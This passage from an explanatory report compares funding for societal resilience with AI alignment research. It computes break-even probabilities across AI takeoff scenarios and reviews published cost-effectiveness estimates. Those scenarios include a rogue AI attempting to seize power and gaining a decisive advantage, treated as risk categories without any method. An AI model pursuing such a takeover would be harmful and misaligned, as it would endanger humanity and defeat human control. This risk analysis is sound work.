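| Fast takeoff with decisive advantage | **Down, but disputed.** Most defences fail, though some built early might keep an AI from gaining the advantage | **Disputed.** There is more risk to remove and less money from others, but fewer chances to learn and less time to use results |

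## At what probabilities does the ranking flip?

Nobody knows which band the future will fall in, so a funder who wants to rank resilience against alignment research has to combine the bands. The standard way is to weight each band by its probability:

value of an option = sum over bands of (probability of band × risk reduction per dollar in that band)

The result is the expected reduction in existential risk from the funder's next dollar. The formula treats the probabilities as fixed, so it leaves out any cases that good defences move from one band to another.

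### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. They show how much another $100 million would reduce existential risk in each band, in hundredths of a percentage point. For example, a 4 means the risk falls by 0.04 percentage points, such as from 10% to 9.96%.

| | Limited rogue AI | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff with decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Resilience** | 4 | 2 | 0 |
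| **Alignment research** | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose a funder gives limited rogue AI a probability of 30%, slow takeoff 30% and fast takeoff 40%. The two options are then worth:

Resilience: (0.3 × 4) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.4 × 0) = 1.8

Alignment research: (0.3 × 1) + (0.3 × 3) + (0.4 × 3) = 2.4

Alignment research ranks first for the first funder. A second funder gives the bands probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, which makes resilience worth 2.6 and alignment research 2.0, so resilience ranks first. The two funders agree on every number in the table and on the chance of a slow takeoff, and differ only on whether to assign 20 percentage points of probability to limited rogue AI or to fast takeoff.

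Resilience achieves 3 more than alignment research in the limited band, 1 less in the slow band and 3 less in the fast band. It therefore ranks first only if

3 × probability of limited > probability of slow + 3 × probability of fast

If slow takeoff has a 30% chance, for example, limited rogue AI has to be more than 10 percentage points likelier than fast takeoff.

Resilience's score of 4 in the limited band is the most questionable number in the table. An earlier example put the risk at 1% in the limited band and 80% in the fast band. At those risks, $100 million of resilience would have to remove 4% of the risk in the limited band to score 4, while alignment research could score 3 in the fast band by removing less than 0.04% of the risk there. Defences work best against weak attackers, but a hundredfold difference is a lot to assume. The 4 is more plausible if limited disasters often escalate.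 If the risk in that band were 5%, resilience would need to remove only 0.8% of it.

### The break-even weight

Many arguments about takeoff are about how likely a fast one is, so it helps to merge the other two bands, limited rogue AI and slow takeoff. If those two are equally likely, resilience averages 3 across them and alignment research averages 2.

Let q be the probability of fast takeoff with decisive advantage. Write r for the value of resilience and a for the value of alignment research, with N for the merged bands and F for fast takeoff. The two options are worth:

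Resilience: (1 − q) × rN + q × rF

Alignment research: (1 − q) × aN + q × aF

They are equally good when

(1 − q) × (rN − aN) = q × (aF − rF)

The left side is what a funder can expect to gain outside fast takeoff by choosing resilience, and the right side is what the same choice can be expected to lose within it. Solving for q gives the break-even weight:

break-even weight = (rN − aN) ÷ [(rN − aN) + (aF − rF)]

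In the example, the ranking flips when the probability of fast takeoff is 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%. Resilience ranks first below that probability, and alignment research ranks first above it.

Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. As Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain in *The threshold model revisited*, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above

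1 ÷ (1 + B ÷ H)

where B is how much the treatment helps someone with the disease and H is how much it harms someone without it. If alignment research is the treatment and fast takeoff is the disease, B is 3, H is 1 and the threshold is again 25%. A treatment that helps the sick three times as much as it harms the healthy is worth giving to many patients who are probably well. In the same way, a funder who thinks fast takeoff is unlikely, at 30%, should still put alignment research first in this example.

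Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula works only if the probability of disease and the outcomes of treatment are independent. It can double-count when doctors define the disease by the event that the treatment prevents, such as a second blood clot. A similar problem arises here because an AI has a decisive advantage only if the defences against it are too weak.

Government economists call this kind of break-even point a switching value. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) defines it as the value at which an option stops being worth the money. In its example, a public project's initial investment of £2 million could rise to about £2.58 million before costs exceeded benefits. An older Treasury guide, quoted in Designing Buildings Wiki's *Switching values*, defines it as the point at which a different option becomes preferred. The break-even weight is a switching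 value in this second sense. It doesn't show whether either option is worth funding, because a break-even weight can exist even when both options are poor.

Choosing the wrong option loses little when the chance of fast takeoff is near the break-even point of 25%. At 30%, alignment research is worth 2.3 and resilience 2.1, so a funder who chooses resilience loses less than a tenth of the benefit. At 90%, alignment research is worth 2.9 and resilience 0.3, so the same mistake loses about 90% of it. This helps funders because precise forecasts are hard to get. Sarma and colleagues find that people who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it is. They advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimising for one estimate. A funder in this example doesn't need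 to know whether the chance of fast takeoff is 50% or 70%, because alignment research is worth more in both cases.

### What moves the break-even weight?

The break-even weight is only as reliable as the values used to calculate it. The table shows several variations of the example, all with limited rogue AI and slow takeoff equally likely.

| Change to the example | rN | aN | rF | aF | Break-even weight on fast takeoff |
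|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 25% |
| Alignment research achieves only 0.5 in fast takeoff | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 67% |
| Resilience achieves 0.5 in fast takeoff | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 29% |
| Alignment research achieves half as much in every band | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 57% |
| Both options achieve twice as much in every band | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 25% |
| Resilience achieves 1 against limited rogue AI instead of 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | None |

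The last row has no break-even weight because alignment research is better both inside and outside fast takeoff. In that case, even a funder certain that fast takeoff would never happen should choose alignment research. As long as alignment research is better within fast takeoff, resilience can rank first only if it is better elsewhere, which in this example means achieving more than 2 in the limited band. A sceptic about resilience could therefore ignore takeoff speed and argue only that limited disasters almost never become existential ones.

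The ranking also depends on how the probability outside fast takeoff is divided between limited rogue AI and strong AI that arrives slowly. If limited rogue AI accounts for less than a quarter of that probability, alignment research ranks first however unlikely fast takeoff is. If limited rogue AI accounts for all of that probability, the break-even probability of fast takeoff rises to 50%. Two people who both give fast takeoff a 30% chance can therefore disagree about the ranking if one expects limited rogue AI and the other expects strong AI that arrives slowly.

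Doubling both options has no effect because the formula depends only on how the gaps compare. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, found something similar in a more detailed model of a different choice. Gan asks whether an AI laboratory should take extra computing power for safety research from its customers or from its research on new capabilities. In the model, taking it from customers is better if they will receive more than 63.5% of the laboratory's computing power once takeoff is over. Below that, it is better to take some from capability research. Cutting the assumed chance of catastrophe from 75% to 25% did not move this threshold, but changing how much safety the extra computing power produced did.

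The break-even weight depends heavily on how much alignment research achieves in fast takeoff. If that value falls from 3 to 0.5, the break-even weight rises from 25% to 67%, and the first funder, who gives fast takeoff a weight of 40%, should switch to resilience. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect a high value for much the same reason as Shlegeris, which is that other people will do less safety work if takeoff is fast.

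That argument may apply better to researchers than to large donors. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045, and expects a faster takeoff the sooner this happens. In the 2027 case, it expects talented people to be scarcer than money, because starting projects and training researchers takes time. A skilled researcher might therefore achieve 3 in fast takeoff while the next $100 million achieves only 0.5, so a researcher and a large donor could reasonably make different choices even if they agreed about every probability.

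*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is more pessimistic about alignment in general. It argues that nobody can guarantee alignment, and that even well-aligned systems can do harm together, so society should invest in resilience now. The paper accepts that alignment research can still be worthwhile without a guarantee. Its argument also isn't specific to fast takeoff, so it may fit the row that halves the value of alignment research everywhere (break-even weight 57%) better than the 67% row.

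The break-even weight also rises if resilience works better in fast takeoff. Raising resilience's value there from 0 to 0.5 has only a small effect, because alignment research is still far ahead. Since only the gap between the two matters, resilience would need a value of 2.5 in fast takeoff to raise the break-even weight to 67%. Buterin's hopes for defence would therefore have to be largely right to change the ranking for a funder who gives fast takeoff an even chance.

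The example also assumes that preventing a catastrophe is equally valuable in every band. Forethought suggests it may not be, because a few people might seize power after a sudden takeoff even if AI didn't. Two of its researchers separately estimated how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover. One gave scores of 0.21 for the 2027 timeline and 0.27 for the 2035 timeline, and the other gave 0.044 and 0.068. Their scores differ widely, but both rated the later timeline as better, by 29% and 54%. If futures outside fast takeoff were better by the same margins, the break-even weight would rise from 25% to between 30% and 34%. The researchers caution that they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day, so their estimates are a better reason to test the assumption than to adopt their figures.

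Finally, the ranking applies only to the next dollar. Suppose, as in the earlier model of industry spending, that the value of another dollar for alignment research is inversely proportional to total spending on it. The first funder values that dollar at 2.4 for alignment research and 1.8 for resilience. If total alignment spending grew by a third, another dollar for alignment would also be worth 1.8. If the world was already spending $1 billion a year on alignment, a donor with $1 billion to give would reach that point after giving about a third of it to alignment, and should then start funding both.

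### Betting on worlds where action helps

A band in which neither option achieves anything has no effect on the ranking, however likely it is. Suppose fast takeoff has a 95% chance, and alignment research and resilience both achieve nothing in it. Resilience is then worth 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, and alignment research is worth 0.05 × 2 = 0.10. Resilience ranks first because it does better in the other 5% of futures, although neither option does much good overall.

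Someone in an online debate about AI strategy gave an example of this reasoning. In it, slow takeoff has an 80% chance and fast takeoff 20%. Strategy A has a 50% chance of saving humanity if takeoff is slow and no chance if it is fast. Strategy B has a 5% chance either way. A's overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, compared with 5% for B, so A is the better bet even though it fails if takeoff is fast.

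The other person in the debate objected that people live in one specific world, and that if survival is hard there, they should face this instead of hoping for a slow takeoff. This would be a good reply to someone who refused to believe in fast takeoff, but A's supporter accepted that it might happen and was choosing without knowing which world was real. By the break-even formula, A is better unless the chance of fast takeoff is above 90%, so slow takeoff doesn't have to be likely.

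*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* gives this idea its best-known name. In card games, an out is a card that would let a losing player win. A player who can win only by drawing a queen should play as if the next card will be a queen, because otherwise nothing they do matters. The essay responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that humanity is very likely doomed. Its author finds the attitude of "dying with dignity" demotivating and prefers playing to your outs.

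However, a funder can wrongly reverse the ranking by treating a band in which only one option fails as one in which both do. Suppose the first funder decides that fast takeoff would be fatal whatever anyone did, and drops it from the calculation. Limited rogue AI and slow takeoff now have a 50% chance each, so resilience leads alignment research by 3 to 2. But alignment research was worth 3 in fast takeoff, and half of its total value of 2.4 came from there.

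Another danger is that people will make one convenient assumption after another. A funder might assume that takeoff will be slow, that governments will cooperate, and that companies will install the defences. If a plan relies on five assumptions, and each has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 17%. The plan may still be the best available, but the funder has to multiply its benefit by 0.17 before comparing it with a plan that needs fewer assumptions.

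Sarma and colleagues warn planners against anchoring on comfortable futures that seem probable. They note that plans for harder scenarios often produce tools that also work in easier ones. Action may also help most in uncomfortable futures. Cotton-Barratt and Ord looked for the futures in which extra safety research would do the most good and concluded that researchers should focus on fast takeoff.

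### What is it worth to learn the band first?

If the best choice depends on the band, a funder might want to learn more before spending. The expected value of perfect information is the most that learning more could be worth. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022), a machine-learning paper, describes it as the price a decision-maker should be willing to pay to learn the true state of something uncertain.

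For the first funder, with probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%, the best choice without more information is alignment research, worth 2.4. If a perfect forecaster could reveal whether takeoff would be fast, the funder would choose alignment research for a fast takeoff and resilience otherwise, with an expected value of 3 in either case. The information would therefore raise the expected value by 0.6, from 2.4 to 3.

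A forecaster who could distinguish all three bands would be more useful. The funder would choose resilience for limited rogue AI and alignment research for the other two:

(0.3 × 4) + (0.3 × 3) + (0.4 × 3) = 3.3

This is 0.9 better than choosing without information. The extra 0.3 comes from slow takeoff, where the funder would otherwise have chosen resilience and got 2 instead of 3.

Suppose the funder has $100 million and every dollar does the same amount of good. Knowing for certain whether takeoff will be fast would be worth up to $20 million, because the remaining $80 million spent with that knowledge would achieve as much as $100 million spent without it. That is a generous research budget, but real forecasts are far from perfect and would be worth less.

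Information is most valuable near the break-even weight. If limited rogue AI and slow takeoff are equally likely, learning whether takeoff will be fast is worth 0.75 when fast takeoff has a 25% probability, but only 0.1 when it has a 90% probability, because the funder would probably have made the right choice anyway. The information is worth nothing to someone who would make the same choice whatever the answer. In Gan's model, for example, committing to a fixed split of computing power before knowing how safety research works usually did only slightly worse than choosing afterward. The main exception was when safety research also sped up capability research. This shows that an important uncertainty isn't always worth resolving before acting, but not that learning the band would be worth little, because Gan assumes a takeoff lasting 18 months at full speed.

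The delay in getting information can also cancel the benefit of having it. Suppose it takes three years to find out whether takeoff will be fast, and that starting resilience work that late reduces what it achieves outside fast takeoff from 3 to 2. Even if alignment research lost nothing by waiting, the first funder would get (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 3), or 2.4, which is what alignment research offers today. A funder can avoid some of this loss by paying now for the defences that take longest to build, while forecasters work on the question.

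## What have published cost-effectiveness comparisons found?

The worked examples so far used invented values, but a few researchers have tried to estimate real ones. The most direct comparison comes from a team connected with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) compared preparations for a worldwide loss of electricity with AI safety research (here roughly the same as alignment research). They concluded that the next dollar should almost certainly go to the preparations. Their result is less informative about rogue AI, because most of the disasters they considered have nothing to do with AI.

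### Preparing for life without electricity

Protecting the world's power grids against solar storms and nuclear explosions in the upper atmosphere would cost about $100 billion. Denkenberger and colleagues studied a programme costing roughly $30 million to $50 million that would help people live without the grid. A $5 million radio network with ten large stations and 4,000 receivers would put 80% of the world's population within a day's journey of a receiver, even without motor vehicles. People could then print instructions for making water safe, building farm tools and converting cars so that cattle could pull them. Governments would also plan in advance where to move people whose basic needs they couldn't meet at home.

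The yearly benefit of such a programme is

chance of losing industry × share of humanity's long-term potential lost × share of that loss the programme prevents

All three numbers are very uncertain, so the team drew values from wide ranges 32,000 times. They did this with two sets of inputs, one mostly from David Denkenberger and a poll at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The other set came from his co-author Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The table shows the average inputs for a worldwide loss of industry.

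| | Poll-based inputs | Sandberg's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Share of long-term potential lost | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the programme prevents | 40% | 3% |
| Cost of the programme | $30 million | $50 million |
| Years for which it stays useful | 25 | 20 |

Multiplying Sandberg's first three numbers gives a benefit of about 0.0002% of humanity's long-term potential for each year of preparedness. The poll-based numbers give about 0.02%. The poll-based estimate also includes a large benefit in smaller disasters that disable a tenth of world industry, which brings its yearly total to 0.07%, about 400 times Sandberg's figure. The estimates in the table differ most on how much of the loss radios and instructions would prevent (40% or 3%).

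The poll is probably the weakest part of the evidence. Respondents were attending a presentation on the subject, and people who choose to attend may take the danger more seriously than most experts do. Respondents also had to pick from broad ranges, the highest being 10% to 100%. The team recorded every answer in that range as 30%, and half of the answers about the damage from losing industry fell there.

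For AI safety, the team adapted an earlier model from the Oxford Prioritisation Project. They assumed that the world would spend $3 billion on AI safety and estimated what one more dollar would add. For the electricity programme, they assumed that the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total spent so far. People had spent less than $100,000 on the programme, so the next dollar was worth about 300 times as much as the 30 millionth dollar.

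| Compared with AI safety research | Poll-based inputs | Sandberg's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Next dollar: average value | 5,000 times | 20 times |
| Next dollar: confidence that it does more good | 99+% | 99% |
| Last dollar of the programme: average value | 20 times | 0.05 times |
| Last dollar of the programme: confidence that it does more good | 88% | 50% |

In the bottom right of the table, one option has a twentieth of the other's average value but still has an even chance of being better. This can happen when the other option is much more of a gamble. Suppose option A always achieves 1, while option B has a 50% chance of achieving 0.1 and a 50% chance of achieving 39.9. A beats B half the time, even though B averages 20. Similarly, AI safety research may achieve very little, but it has a small chance of achieving an enormous amount.

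A funder who wants the largest expected reduction in risk should use the averages. Denkenberger and colleagues think the confidence figures are probably more reliable, because a few extreme runs can dominate an average. That concern is fair, particularly for the 5,000 figure. But a funder who ignored rare, very large benefits would have little reason to work on existential risk, so the averages are still the better guide to the ranking.

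### Backup foods and their critics

The same four researchers applied this method to foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, which could feed people if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (2022) reports 98% confidence that the next dollar spent on these foods does more good than a dollar spent on AI safety, and 84% confidence for the 100 millionth dollar. Those figures used inputs based partly on a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes. With Sandberg's inputs instead, the figures were 99% and 93%.

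The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, asked three people to assess the foods paper, and they gave it overall ratings of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. The harshest evaluator praised the subject and much of the scholarship but thought the numerical conclusions deserved much less confidence. This evaluator found it absurd on its face that $86 million could remove about 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war, since the estimate seemed to leave out the cost of spreading the knowledge and supplying materials. The team replied that the figure covered only work done before a disaster, and that this work would probably keep spending afterwards well below the cost of storing food, but they agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low.

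The same evaluator questioned whether the first dollars are the most valuable. If inventing a usable food costs $86 million, the first dollar might achieve nothing until someone supplies the rest. The team answered that some early research is cheap and makes success more likely. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that the next dollar is worth hundreds of times as much as the last. The paper's very high estimates of the next dollar's value depend on this assumption, and the evaluator was surprised that the paper didn't test it.

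Anca Hanea, who studies decisions under uncertainty, asked whether the models of food and AI were independent. The team conceded that treating them as independent was a simplification. For example, AI in nuclear command systems could change the chance of war, and a war could destroy the factories that make AI chips. The third evaluator, the political scientist Scott Janzwood, noted that three of the four authors were associated with ALLFED, which would benefit from more funding for this work, but he thought they had disclosed this sufficiently. The team also said that they had wanted to attract money to resilient foods and had not meant to suggest taking it from AI safety.

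### What the models leave out about AI

Neither paper varies takeoff speed or capability level. Each uses a single range of values for what a dollar of AI safety research achieves, whether AI takes ten years or ten days to pass human level. That range must be an average over these futures, but the papers don't give the weights.

Denkenberger and colleagues call their conclusion robust because they tested it by moving inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges until AI safety came out ahead. This took seven of the poll-based inputs, or four of Sandberg's. All of these inputs concerned resilience, such as the cost of the programme and the yearly chance of a disaster. The team didn't vary the AI inputs because the Oxford project had already discussed their uncertainty. The test also covered only the next dollar spent, for which resilience had its largest lead. The ranking therefore holds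 under quite pessimistic assumptions about resilience, but the test doesn't show whether it would hold if AI safety research were worth ten times as much as the model assumes.

The first Unjournal evaluator made a related criticism of the foods paper. Readers can't easily tell whether a ratio is high because resilient food is a good investment or because the model makes AI safety look like a bad one.

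The most important threats on the resilience side of the comparison are solar storms, nuclear explosions and pandemics. A solar storm can burn out transformers, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere can disable electronics across part of a continent, and a severe pandemic can keep so many people from work that power stations can't run. The paper also lists cyberattacks, which an AI could carry out, but the team knew of no estimate of how likely a large enough attack is. They cite numerical evidence only for solar storms and nuclear war.

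A fast takeoff therefore doesn't directly cancel this benefit. If a solar storm destroys the grid in 2029, a backup radio is just as useful whether AI later takes off over a month or a decade. Likewise, the 99% figures are not evidence that resilience works against a rogue AI.

One exception is that people might deliberately cut off electricity worldwide to stop a rogue AI, as Denkenberger and colleagues remark. They don't estimate how likely this is. Sandberg's 0.09% a year adds up to a 1.8% chance over 20 years. If a funder thought there was also a 2% chance of a deliberate worldwide shutdown in that time, the chance that people would need the programme would roughly double. This extra benefit would come mostly from cases of limited rogue AI and slow takeoff, where a shutdown might still work if people could survive it.

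### How early superintelligence shortens the benefit

If superintelligence arrives before a solar storm, preparations such as the radios will be useful for fewer years than the papers assume. They would no longer matter if a misaligned superintelligence took over. A storm can only do its damage while people depend on a vulnerable grid, and an aligned superintelligence could presumably protect the grid or repair it quickly.

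With the poll-based inputs, the chance of a worldwide loss of industry is 0.3% per year, or about 7.5% over 25 years. If superintelligence arrives in five years, the total risk before then is only 1.5%, so the preparations do a fifth as much good. If they also take two years to put in place, they cover only the remaining three years, when the total risk is 0.9%.

For the last dollar of the programme, a five-year horizon would reduce the poll-based ratio from 20 to 4. Sandberg assumed 20 years on average, so his ratio would fall to a quarter, from 0.05 to about 0.01. The confidence figures would change less. If the values follow roughly the spreads that the paper reports, 88% would become about 76%, and 50% would become about 28%. (All of this assumes that an early arrival leaves the value of AI safety research unchanged.)

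The foods paper is more vulnerable to this problem. Denkenberger and colleagues report that Sandberg used a range of 30 to 150 years for how long food research would stay useful. The geometric mean of that range is about 67 years, so a five-year horizon would cut the benefit more than tenfold.

The value of the preparations depends on the expected number of years they stay useful, which can be much longer than a funder's best guess. Suppose there is a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives in five years and a 50% chance that it takes at least 25. The preparations then have an average of 15 useful years out of 25, so they keep 60% of their original value. Using the five-year figure alone would understate their value, even for someone who thinks an early arrival is more likely than not.

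This effect depends mainly on when takeoff starts. Takeoff speed matters only because the length of the takeoff adds to the time available. Counting from 2026, a slow takeoff that starts in 2028 and lasts five years leaves seven years in which a solar storm could strike first, while a one-month takeoff in 2045 leaves about 19. This kind of resilience is therefore worth more in the fast takeoff here, which is the reverse of the usual pattern for defences against AI.

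Takeoff speed affects the alignment side of the comparison more than the resilience side, by changing what a dollar of alignment research can achieve. Forethought expects earlier takeoffs to be faster, so a funder who becomes more worried about fast takeoff may also need to use a shorter time horizon.

### An outside estimate

In 2022, Marie Buhl made a rough independent estimate for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Rethink Priorities' *Speedrun* considers a series of pilot projects, costing $10 million to $100 million in total, to test how quickly people could scale up backup foods such as seaweed. Buhl multiplied four quantities:

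- the chance of a major nuclear war this century (5% to 26%)
- the chance that such a war leads to an existential catastrophe (0.12% to 2%)
- the chance that the pilots lead to strong food plans (15% to 60%)
- the share of the risk from nuclear winter that such plans would remove (5% to 30%)

The estimated cost of reducing existential risk by 0.01 percentage points through the project was about $260 million. Buhl stressed that this was very uncertain, with a range of $2.2 million to $2.7 billion, and that the last two inputs were based on intuition. The study took 15 to 20 hours. The project met the organisation's usual standard of $500 million per 0.01 points but not its stricter one of $100 million, though both standards were already out of date when the study appeared.

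ALLFED's estimates are about 100 times more favourable, mainly because they assume that a full-scale nuclear war could do more damage to humanity's long-term potential. The foods paper puts the loss at between 1% and 90%, while Buhl's range only goes up to 2%. Buhl suspected that the people ALLFED surveyed were thinking about every effect of a nuclear war, not just hunger. If so, her figure is the better guide to how much emergency food production could help, because measures such as seaweed farming can't undo the other effects.

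*Increase in future potential due to mitigating food shocks* estimates that completely preventing the effects of such food shortages around the world would improve humanity's prospects by about 0.37 percentage points. It considers such projects good investments if they cost no more than about $250 million per 0.01 points gained. A $10 million project would meet this standard if it achieved only a thousandth of what complete prevention would.

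That may be too optimistic about the direction of the effect. A commenter on Buhl's study gave a similar central estimate, but with a range from a loss of 0.74 points to a gain of 2 points. A loss is possible because food aid changes which countries have influence after the disaster. This effect is speculative and hard to weigh, but it is a reason for more doubt than either ALLFED paper expresses.

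Some funders care mainly about people alive today. CEARCH's *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter* estimates that a campaign costing about $1 million to improve government food plans would prevent 6,000 deaths on average, or one for about every $170. It also estimates that the campaign is around 30 times as cost-effective as a typical charity recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. It doesn't compare the campaign with AI safety, but that comparison isn't necessary, because the campaign could be an excellent way to save lives even if it hardly affected existential risk.

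### What has changed since 2021?

Denkenberger updated the comparison in a 2026 discussion of *Introducing Impact List*, a post about a website that ranks philanthropists by how much good their donations do. He made four points:

- AI timelines have become much shorter, which leaves fewer years for the preparations to be useful.
- The world will spend far more than $3 billion on AI safety, which makes another dollar for it less valuable.
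- The yearly risk of nuclear war has risen with the war in Ukraine and could rise further as AI destabilises relations between countries.
- AI has raised the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic.

The first change favours AI safety and the others favour resilience. Denkenberger thinks the changes roughly cancel out for resilience spending in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

This is plausible but depends on the numbers. Suppose shorter timelines cut the value of resilience to a fifth, and total spending on AI safety reaches $30 billion instead of $3 billion. If the value of another dollar is inversely proportional to total spending, another dollar for AI safety becomes a tenth as valuable. The cost-effectiveness of resilience relative to AI safety then doubles. If spending reached only $6 billion, it would fall by a factor of 2.5.

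The update also makes it possible to compare the outside estimates directly. Impact List puts the cost of AI safety at $1.2 million for each one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk, or $120 million per 0.01 percentage points. Denkenberger's papers had a median of $2.5 million for the 3 billionth dollar, or $250 million per 0.01 points. Buhl's $260 million for backup foods is about the same as the figure from Denkenberger's papers and about twice Impact List's. Denkenberger described outside estimates as closer to on par with AI safety, in contrast to his own papers.

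The website is less favourable to ALLFED than Buhl's estimate alone. Its creator used AI models to make a separate estimate, which assumed that a donation to ALLFED achieves a third as much per dollar as Buhl's pilots. That would put the cost at about $780 million per 0.01 points. Denkenberger objected that the opposite was more likely, because ALLFED has received little money and now plans cheaper pilots, such as growing plants in simulated nuclear-winter conditions. His point about cheaper pilots is reasonable, though he has an interest in the answer.

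Early superintelligence would change Buhl's estimate even more than the estimate for ALLFED's electricity programme. Buhl counted nuclear risk over the remaining 78 years of the century. If only the five years before superintelligence count, and the yearly risk stays the same, the cost of reducing risk by 0.01 percentage points rises from $260 million to about $4 billion. The project would meet the old $500 million standard only if superintelligence were at least about 40 years away.

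The papers' estimates of the next dollar's value are also becoming outdated. They assumed the electricity programme had received less than $100,000. The Survival & Flourishing Fund lists more than $580,000 in 2026 grants to ALLFED from Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. The grants support ALLFED's general work, so only part may go to electricity. But if total spending on that programme has reached $1 million, the next dollar is a tenth as valuable as in 2021 under the model's rule.

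### How much should society spend in total?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses an economic model to address how much to spend on AI risk overall, which comparing two options doesn't settle. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the US produces per person in a year.

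In Jones's central case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending could remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs, but it was zero in a third of them.

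The zeros help to explain what takeoff speed could do. Spending is not worthwhile in the model when

effectiveness × years × value of the removable risk < 1

The last term is the value of the lives that spending could save, measured in years of income. In the central case, the left side is roughly 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, the left side would be 0.6, and the best policy would be to spend nothing. A fast takeoff could easily make resilience that much less effective.

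But a fast takeoff also raises the risk. If AI had a 20% chance of killing everyone and spending could remove at most a fortieth of that, the removable risk would be half a percentage point. This is the same as in the central case, so removing it would be worth just as much.

Jones doesn't distinguish alignment research from resilience, so the model can't rank them. It also varies timelines instead of takeoff speed. In the model, the best policy is to spend 16.9% of GDP a year if the danger arrives in five years and 10.2% if it arrives in twenty. Despite its higher yearly rate, the five-year programme spends less than half as much in total and removes less of the risk.

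### Which rankings could the band weights reverse?

A funder who gives fast takeoff a different probability would get a different average value for AI safety research. To see how much this could matter, set the published value at 1. Suppose that this figure assumed a 10% chance of fast takeoff with decisive advantage, and that a dollar of AI safety research achieves 5.5 there and 0.5 elsewhere:

(0.9 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 5.5) = 1

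The papers give no such breakdown, so these numbers are invented. The electricity programme's value is nearly the same in every band if the timeline is the same, because it comes mostly from solar storms, wars and pandemics. By the break-even method, AI safety catches up when

0.5 + (5 × probability of fast takeoff) = value of resilience

The last column of the table applies this to the five-year ratios.

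| Dollar spent on the electricity programme | Published ratio to AI safety | Ratio with a five-year horizon | Probability of fast takeoff at which AI safety catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next dollar, poll-based inputs | 5,000 | 1,000 | None: resilience always leads |
| Last dollar, poll-based inputs | 20 | 4 | 70% |
| Next dollar, Sandberg's inputs | 20 | 5 | 90% |
| Last dollar, Sandberg's inputs | 0.05 | About 0.01 | None: AI safety always leads |

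The gap of 5,000 is far too large to close by changing the band weights. Even if AI safety research achieved nothing outside fast takeoff, going from a 10% chance of fast takeoff to certainty would make the research only ten times as valuable. A gap of 1,000 could close only if the original estimate gave fast takeoff a probability of one in a thousand or less. In this example, changing the weights can't reverse the published ratios of 20 either, unless a shorter horizon has already reduced them, so a reversal requires changes in both timelines and takeoff speed.

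Sandberg's ranking of AI safety above resilience for the last dollar is hard to reverse. Even without a fast takeoff, AI safety has a value of 0.5, ten times the published value of resilience. Resilience would rank first only if AI safety research were almost useless without a fast takeoff and a fast takeoff were very unlikely.

The outside estimates are much closer. Buhl's figure for backup foods and the papers' median for AI safety give a ratio of about 1, so AI safety ranks higher only if the probability of fast takeoff is above about 9%. With a five-year horizon, however, the foods would be far less cost-effective than AI safety in every band.

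The rows for the next dollar also depend on the assumption that early spending is hundreds of times more valuable than later spending. If the Unjournal evaluator is right that a programme may achieve little until it is complete, the average value over the whole programme is a better guide. In the 2021 paper, that average is 100 times that of AI safety with the poll-based inputs and 0.2 times with Sandberg's. A five-year horizon reduces these ratios to 20 and 0.05, and no probability of fast takeoff reverses either ranking in this example. A field test of the radios and instructions would then be more useful for choosing between this programme and AI safety than a better forecast of takeoff speed.

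## How likely is each scenario on the evidence of late 2026?

Backup radios and mushrooms are useful mostly in disasters that don't involve rogue AI, but the value of defences against rogue AI depends heavily on the band weights. Nobody can measure these weights the way engineers measure the yearly chance of a flood, because no AI takeoff has happened. A funder has to estimate how likely takeoff is to finish within months, and how likely an AI is to be strong enough to succeed the first time it tries to seize power. By late 2026 there was a lot of evidence about how fast AI was improving, but much less about when an AI would choose to make that attempt.

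### From automated coding to superintelligence

The most detailed public forecast of takeoff speed comes from the group behind AI 2027. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates progress at a leading AI company in three stages:

1. AI improves until it can do all of the company's coding.
2. AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. The company then no longer needs human researchers.
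3. AI improves itself until it is superintelligent. The model defines this as a lead over the best humans that is twice as large as their own lead over a typical professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

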